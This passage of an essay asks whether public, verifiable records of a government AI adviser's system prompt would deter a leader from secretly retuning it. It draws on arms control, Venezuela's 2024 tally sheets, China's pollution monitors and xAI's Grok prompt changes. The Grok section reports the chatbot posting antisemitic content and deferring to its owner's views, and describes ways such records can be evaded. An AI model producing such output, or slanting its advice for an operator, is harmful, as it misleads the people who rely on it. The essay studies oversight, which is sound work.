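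A public record might make such refusals more likely by helping opponents coordinate. The political scientist Barry Weingast made a general version of this argument in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can survive a protest by either of two groups of citizens but not by both together, so he can mistreat one group while keeping the support of the other. Even if both groups would like to stop him, each may stay quiet for fear of protesting alone. Weingast argues that a constitution helps if it gives both groups the same idea of what counts as a violation.

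Imagine two factions in a cabinet that have both heard that the leader changed the adviser. If they protest together, they force him to reverse the change, and each gains 3. A faction that protests alone loses 5. If r is the chance that the other faction will join in, protesting is worthwhile when

3r − 5(1 − r) > 0

which means that r must exceed 0.625. On the strength of a private rumour, each faction might put r at 0.4 and say nothing. If the log alerts both at once, as in the case of the senior party figures, r might rise to 0.7. The leader would then face a protest although neither faction had become any braver or stronger.

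Factions in the government can deter a leader only if they agree on which changes to the adviser are violations, so the cabinet would need to set a rule in advance, for example that nobody may edit the system prompt without three ministers' signatures. The leader can also divide the factions. If the adviser recommends a bigger military budget after being retuned, the generals have a reason to overlook the change.

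### After detection

Cold War strategists faced a similar problem with arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless he feared that the consequences would outweigh his gains. In a *Foreign Affairs* article the next year, "After Detection—What?", Iklé warned that a violator might expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). A leader could do the same by arresting the first official who complains, dismissing the auditor, and waiting for press coverage to fade.

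Iklé distinguished measures that restore the earlier situation from measures that punish. Restoration deters poorly because the violator risks only what he gained by cheating. A leader who risks only having to reinstate the old prompt has little reason not to try a new one. Punishment deters better, but those who impose it must accept burdens or risks themselves. Iklé thought that states would have to show they were ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Ministers who want to deter a leader would have to be ready to risk their jobs, and perhaps their freedom.

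He also doubted that world opinion would achieve much, partly because "memory is so short". He expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, so the leaders who most need restraining may be the hardest to deter.

Roberts adds two difficulties from the following forty years. Countries that a violation did not threaten often showed little interest in enforcement, as when Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme. An agriculture minister may also care little about altered advice on policing. Governments also disputed the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Signed records would leave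 less to argue about than secret intelligence does, but governments could still decline to act.

Iklé's pessimism was only partly justified. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, and many states had complied with them. The US negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to make the decisions Washington wanted during the 1990s nuclear crisis. But those agreements had the backing of powerful states and specialised organisations, which an autocrat's adviser is unlikely to have.

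A leader can also retune the adviser openly, in which case p is already 1 and better detection adds nothing. He might present the change as an improvement. Forethought notes, with approval, that a US executive order already requires government AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Another leader could claim to be enforcing a similar rule when he removes criticism of his own record. His opponents would then have to argue about what neutrality means, which is harder than showing that he cheated. The log would still establish the date of the change and, if someone later opened the commitment, its exact wording.

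### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, a false count was nearly certain to be detected. *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (Carter Center, 2025), a report by an American nonprofit that observed the vote, explains that each voting machine printed a tally sheet when the polls closed. The sheet carried a hash, a digital signature and a code that a phone could read. Poll workers and party witnesses signed it, and the witnesses were entitled to copies. Tens of thousands of people therefore had access to signed parts of the result before the National Electoral Council announced anything.

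Shortly after midnight, the council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won. It did not release results by polling station, blaming a cyberattack for which it gave no evidence. The opposition then published tally sheets from 81.7% of the country's 30,026 polling stations.

| Source of the figures | Maduro | Edmundo González |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, 29 July | 51.2% | 44.2% |
| Electoral council, 2 August | 51.9% | 43.1% |
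| Published tally sheets | 30.4% | 67.1% |
| Tally sheets, if every registered voter at the missing stations had chosen Maduro | 47.8% | 50.2% |

The last row accounts for the incomplete coverage. The missing stations were not a random sample, since the opposition had sheets from 93% of stations in the state of Aragua but only 66% in Carabobo. But González led by 3,915,001 votes on the published sheets, and the missing stations had only 3,576,544 registered voters, so Maduro could not have caught up even if all of them had voted for him.

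The Carter Center compared the opposition's typed figures with photographs of the sheets at 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. If more than 3% of the entries had been wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of that size would have been less than 5%. This comparison tested only the typing. To check whether the sheets were genuine, the centre examined several originals as well as the photographs, and found the expected security paper, signatures and hashes. The photographs also varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of volunteers using their own phones. The government called the sheets forgeries, but the centre considered forgery on that scale implausible.

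Others extracted the data themselves. The Associated Press (AP) managed to read 96% of the published sheets, and its review cast doubt on the official result. MOE, a Colombian election-monitoring group, built a database of 21,952 sheets for its *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), after setting aside 2,580 whose images its software could not read.

According to CBS News, Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told diplomats that the ruling party's own witnesses had collected the same evidence. Neither the party nor the council published its copies.

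#### What followed

The council cancelled three audits scheduled for after the election, including one that would have compared the machines' memories with the paper receipts. Maduro asked the supreme court to review the result. The court examined undisclosed material without opposition witnesses and confirmed his victory on 22 August. By then, according to the human rights group Foro Penal, the authorities had made more than 1,500 illegal arrests. González fled to Spain in September, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado went into hiding. More than 20 countries and organisations had called for the tally sheets to be published, without success.

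Maduro stayed in office until January 2026, when a US military operation removed him. This hardly enforced the vote, because power passed to Delcy Rodríguez, who had been his vice president, and not to González. On the second anniversary of the election, in July 2026, Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) reported that the council had still not published the results.

The records may still have some political effect. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that Rodríguez's government has been negotiating with the opposition since August over a new electoral council, a new supreme court and elections. On 29 October she promised elections under a "renewed" authority but gave no date. Infobae's *El chavismo y la oposición prevén cerrar este viernes en Caracas* (2026) reported on 20 November that Washington wanted the council's renewal to start a six-month period for calling a presidential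 election.

The authorities went ahead even though p was close to 1. They may have judged q to be low because they controlled the courts, the council and the army. But b was also exceptionally large, since Maduro stood to lose the presidency. A leader who only wants kinder advice about his budget has less to gain, so a modest risk of punishment might be enough to stop him. But his opponents would also have less to be angry about, so the case doesn't show whether detection would deter a leader from tampering with an adviser.

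The opposition's tally sheets also had an obvious meaning, because everyone agreed that the candidate with more votes should win. An adviser's verifiers would lack that advantage, since two signed manifests with different hashes have no obvious meaning.

### China's air-quality monitors

Records have constrained officials in an autocracy when somebody above them wanted the truth. China's central government depended on cities to report their air pollution, but city officials had an interest in reporting clean air. The government began introducing automatic monitors in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

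Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each of 654 switches to automatic monitoring, which took place on different days in different cities. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day of the switch, so a sudden jump in the reports suggests the earlier figures were too low.

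Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been about 26% too low on average. An earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues also reports that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

This is good evidence that better records can overcome local officials' dishonesty under an authoritarian government. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because automation largely removed the officials' control over the measurements. They may have stopped underreporting because they no longer could, not because they feared punishment. An attested log that creates its own entries would resemble these monitors more than a log that officials fill in by hand would.

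The monitors also served the central government, which could use the readings against a mayor, while mayors had no comparable power over it. The nearest equivalent for an AI adviser is a leader who uses the log to check on his technicians and ministries. China's experience suggests that this could work well, but it offers little evidence about whether the log would deter a leader who personally orders a change to the adviser.

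### Grok's published prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok is a closer match for retuning. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The company said that somebody had modified the system prompt in breach of its policies, and afterwards it started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* recounts. GitHub keeps successive versions of a file and links them by hashes, so outsiders could compare them much as they would compare entries in a log.

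Less than two months later, the company changed the prompt again.

| Date in 2025 | Change | In the published prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | Grok should treat media viewpoints as biased and not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 July | Old instructions return through another part of the code | Apparently not |
| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 15 July | Grok 4 should not rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI | Yes |

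Outsiders quickly noticed the changes to Grok's instructions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the new instructions on the morning of 8 July. Grok was also posting antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates these posts to after the holiday weekend's update. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of 8 July, and Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council was among those who spotted the deletion, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. He suggested that the line might have caused the posts.

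xAI later gave a different explanation, which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions through an "upstream code path", and that they remained active for 16 hours. By testing the instructions separately, it had identified the lines responsible, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

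If this account is right, the file outsiders were watching omitted the lines that caused most of the harm, which is the same weakness as an incomplete manifest. The account also doesn't explain an earlier incident. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes an exchange from the previous weekend in which Grok blamed Jewish executives for spreading progressive ideology through Hollywood. An update late on Monday could not have caused that exchange. MS NOW also raised the possibility that xAI had privately changed Grok in other ways.

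#### How much xAI reversed

xAI acted within days, but it is harder to say how much it took back. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the company removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, while Grok 4's prompt contained a similar permission. After the update of 15 July, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* said that the permission was still there, and BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* said that xAI seemed to have removed it. They may have looked at different prompts or versions. Even a public record can confuse people if it doesn't make clear which file each product uses.

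The change on 15 July addressed another problem. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, linked to the public record of the fix and highlighted the instruction to rely on "independent analysis". The earlier prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views, so reading it would not have revealed this behaviour.

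Grok's answers kept their political direction after the partial reversal. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, in tests by The New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. The shift was greatest on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

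Publishing Grok's prompts made the change quick to detect but didn't deter it. Musk had publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had advertised the July update as a significant improvement, so he was retuning it fairly openly. xAI removed a line only after Grok had praised Hitler in public, and the outrage over those posts probably mattered more than the line being visible on GitHub. A leader would face less of that pressure, because a government adviser's answers normally stay private and he has no customers who might leave.

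### Why a leader would accept the records

A leader who plans to retune the adviser has a reason to refuse a log that others can check. He might still accept one if he fears his subordinates more than he values the freedom to retune, much as the Chinese central government presumably valued accurate readings from its cities. But he could address that fear with a private log, or one that covers every office except his own.

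A public or shared log offers him credibility. Suppose ministers think a plan has a 50% chance of being good. An honest adviser endorses 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, while a retuned adviser endorses everything. If the ministers are certain that the adviser is honest, its endorsement raises their confidence in the plan from 50% to 90%. If they think there is an even chance that the leader has retuned it, the endorsement raises their confidence only to

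0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

because the adviser would endorse a good plan 95% of the time and a bad one 55% of the time. A leader who wants to use the adviser to win over sceptical ministers, foreign lenders or allies could therefore gain by proving that he hasn't touched it. One who rules by command, or who simply enjoys agreeable answers, would gain much less.

A leader could also accept records under pressure or in exchange for something. Venezuela's government agreed to electoral guarantees in 2023 after foreign governments offered it incentives. Before the election, the electoral council let party representatives check the voting system, answered their questions and often adopted their suggestions. It stopped being open after the vote, when the records could undermine the declared result. The tally sheets were still useful because the witnesses already had their copies. Anyone negotiating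 for access to an adviser's log should insist on receiving entries as the operator makes them, since a promise to open the archive later is easy to break.

Some leaders will inherit the record-keeping system from a predecessor, perhaps a more democratic one. They can abolish it, but doing so is visible and may prompt people to ask what they intend to change. That question may be awkward for a new leader who still needs allies, though an established autocrat may hardly care.

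A leader may also accept the records because he never expects to want to change the adviser undetected. Early in his rule, when the economic news is good and his ministers are trustworthy, accurate advice may suit him. By the time he wants more flattering advice, several ministries may depend on the records and outsiders may have years of copies. This is speculative, but it suggests introducing the records before a leader has anything to hide.

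### What detection is worth without punishment

Even if nobody can punish the leader, detection can make retuning less useful to him. If ministers know that the adviser's prompt changed just before it endorsed his plan, they can give the endorsement less weight or ask for the answer that the previous configuration would have given. Let d be the share of his gain that he loses in this way once they know. Retuning then stops being worthwhile if

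b(1 − p·d) < p·q·L

With the earlier numbers (b = 10, L = 100 and the low q of 0.05), a leader who is certain to be detected loses his reason to retune once d exceeds 0.5, meaning that ministers' doubts destroy more than half of the gain. If p is 0.3, he retunes even if d is 1, because he still expects to gain 7 and lose only 1.5. Better detection can therefore deter him even where punishment is unlikely, if he needs other people to believe the adviser. If he wants only to hear praise, d is zero and the original condition applies.

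The ministers benefit even if detection doesn't deter the leader. In the example above, they would give no weight to an endorsement after a proven retuning and would go back to their initial 50%. After an unexplained change that had an even chance of being innocent, they would go to 63%. But they might disregard some good advice because of a harmless update. Greenstone and colleagues found a similar benefit in China, where online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch to automatic pollution monitors. Once people knew how bad the air was, they could protect themselves better, whatever happened to the officials who had misled them.

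A leader may also want to undo his own changes. After a year of flattering forecasts and a failed policy, he might need honest advice and no longer know which of his staff's edits to reverse. He could use the old manifests to identify the last configuration he trusted and restore it from escrowed copies, without admitting to his ministers that he had ever changed it.

Records can also outlast the leader. If he has a 5% chance of losing power each year, there is about a 40% chance that someone else will be able to open them within ten years. France 24's *María Corina Machado anuncia que llevará a Venezuela las actas electorales* (2026) reports that Machado planned to bring the 2024 tally sheets back to Venezuela while also calling for new elections. Iklé worried that public memory was too short to deter anyone, but if copies are kept abroad, a later inquiry at least doesn't have to rely on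 memory.

Such an inquiry could use the AI adviser's configuration records to distinguish a minister who ordered a change from one who followed the altered advice in good faith. Without the records, both could claim that they had been misled by the AI's advice. The records could also clear a technician who installed an update without knowing what it contained.

The prospect of an inquiry could make some leaders more dangerous. A leader who expects prosecution after leaving office has another reason not to leave, and may destroy whatever records he can reach. But the officials who carry out his orders gain less from a retuned adviser than he does, and many will still be working after he has gone. If each change requires a named official's signature, some may refuse to sign or ask for the order in writing. The leader needs only one official to agree, but that official will know that people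 the leader cannot reach already have the signature.
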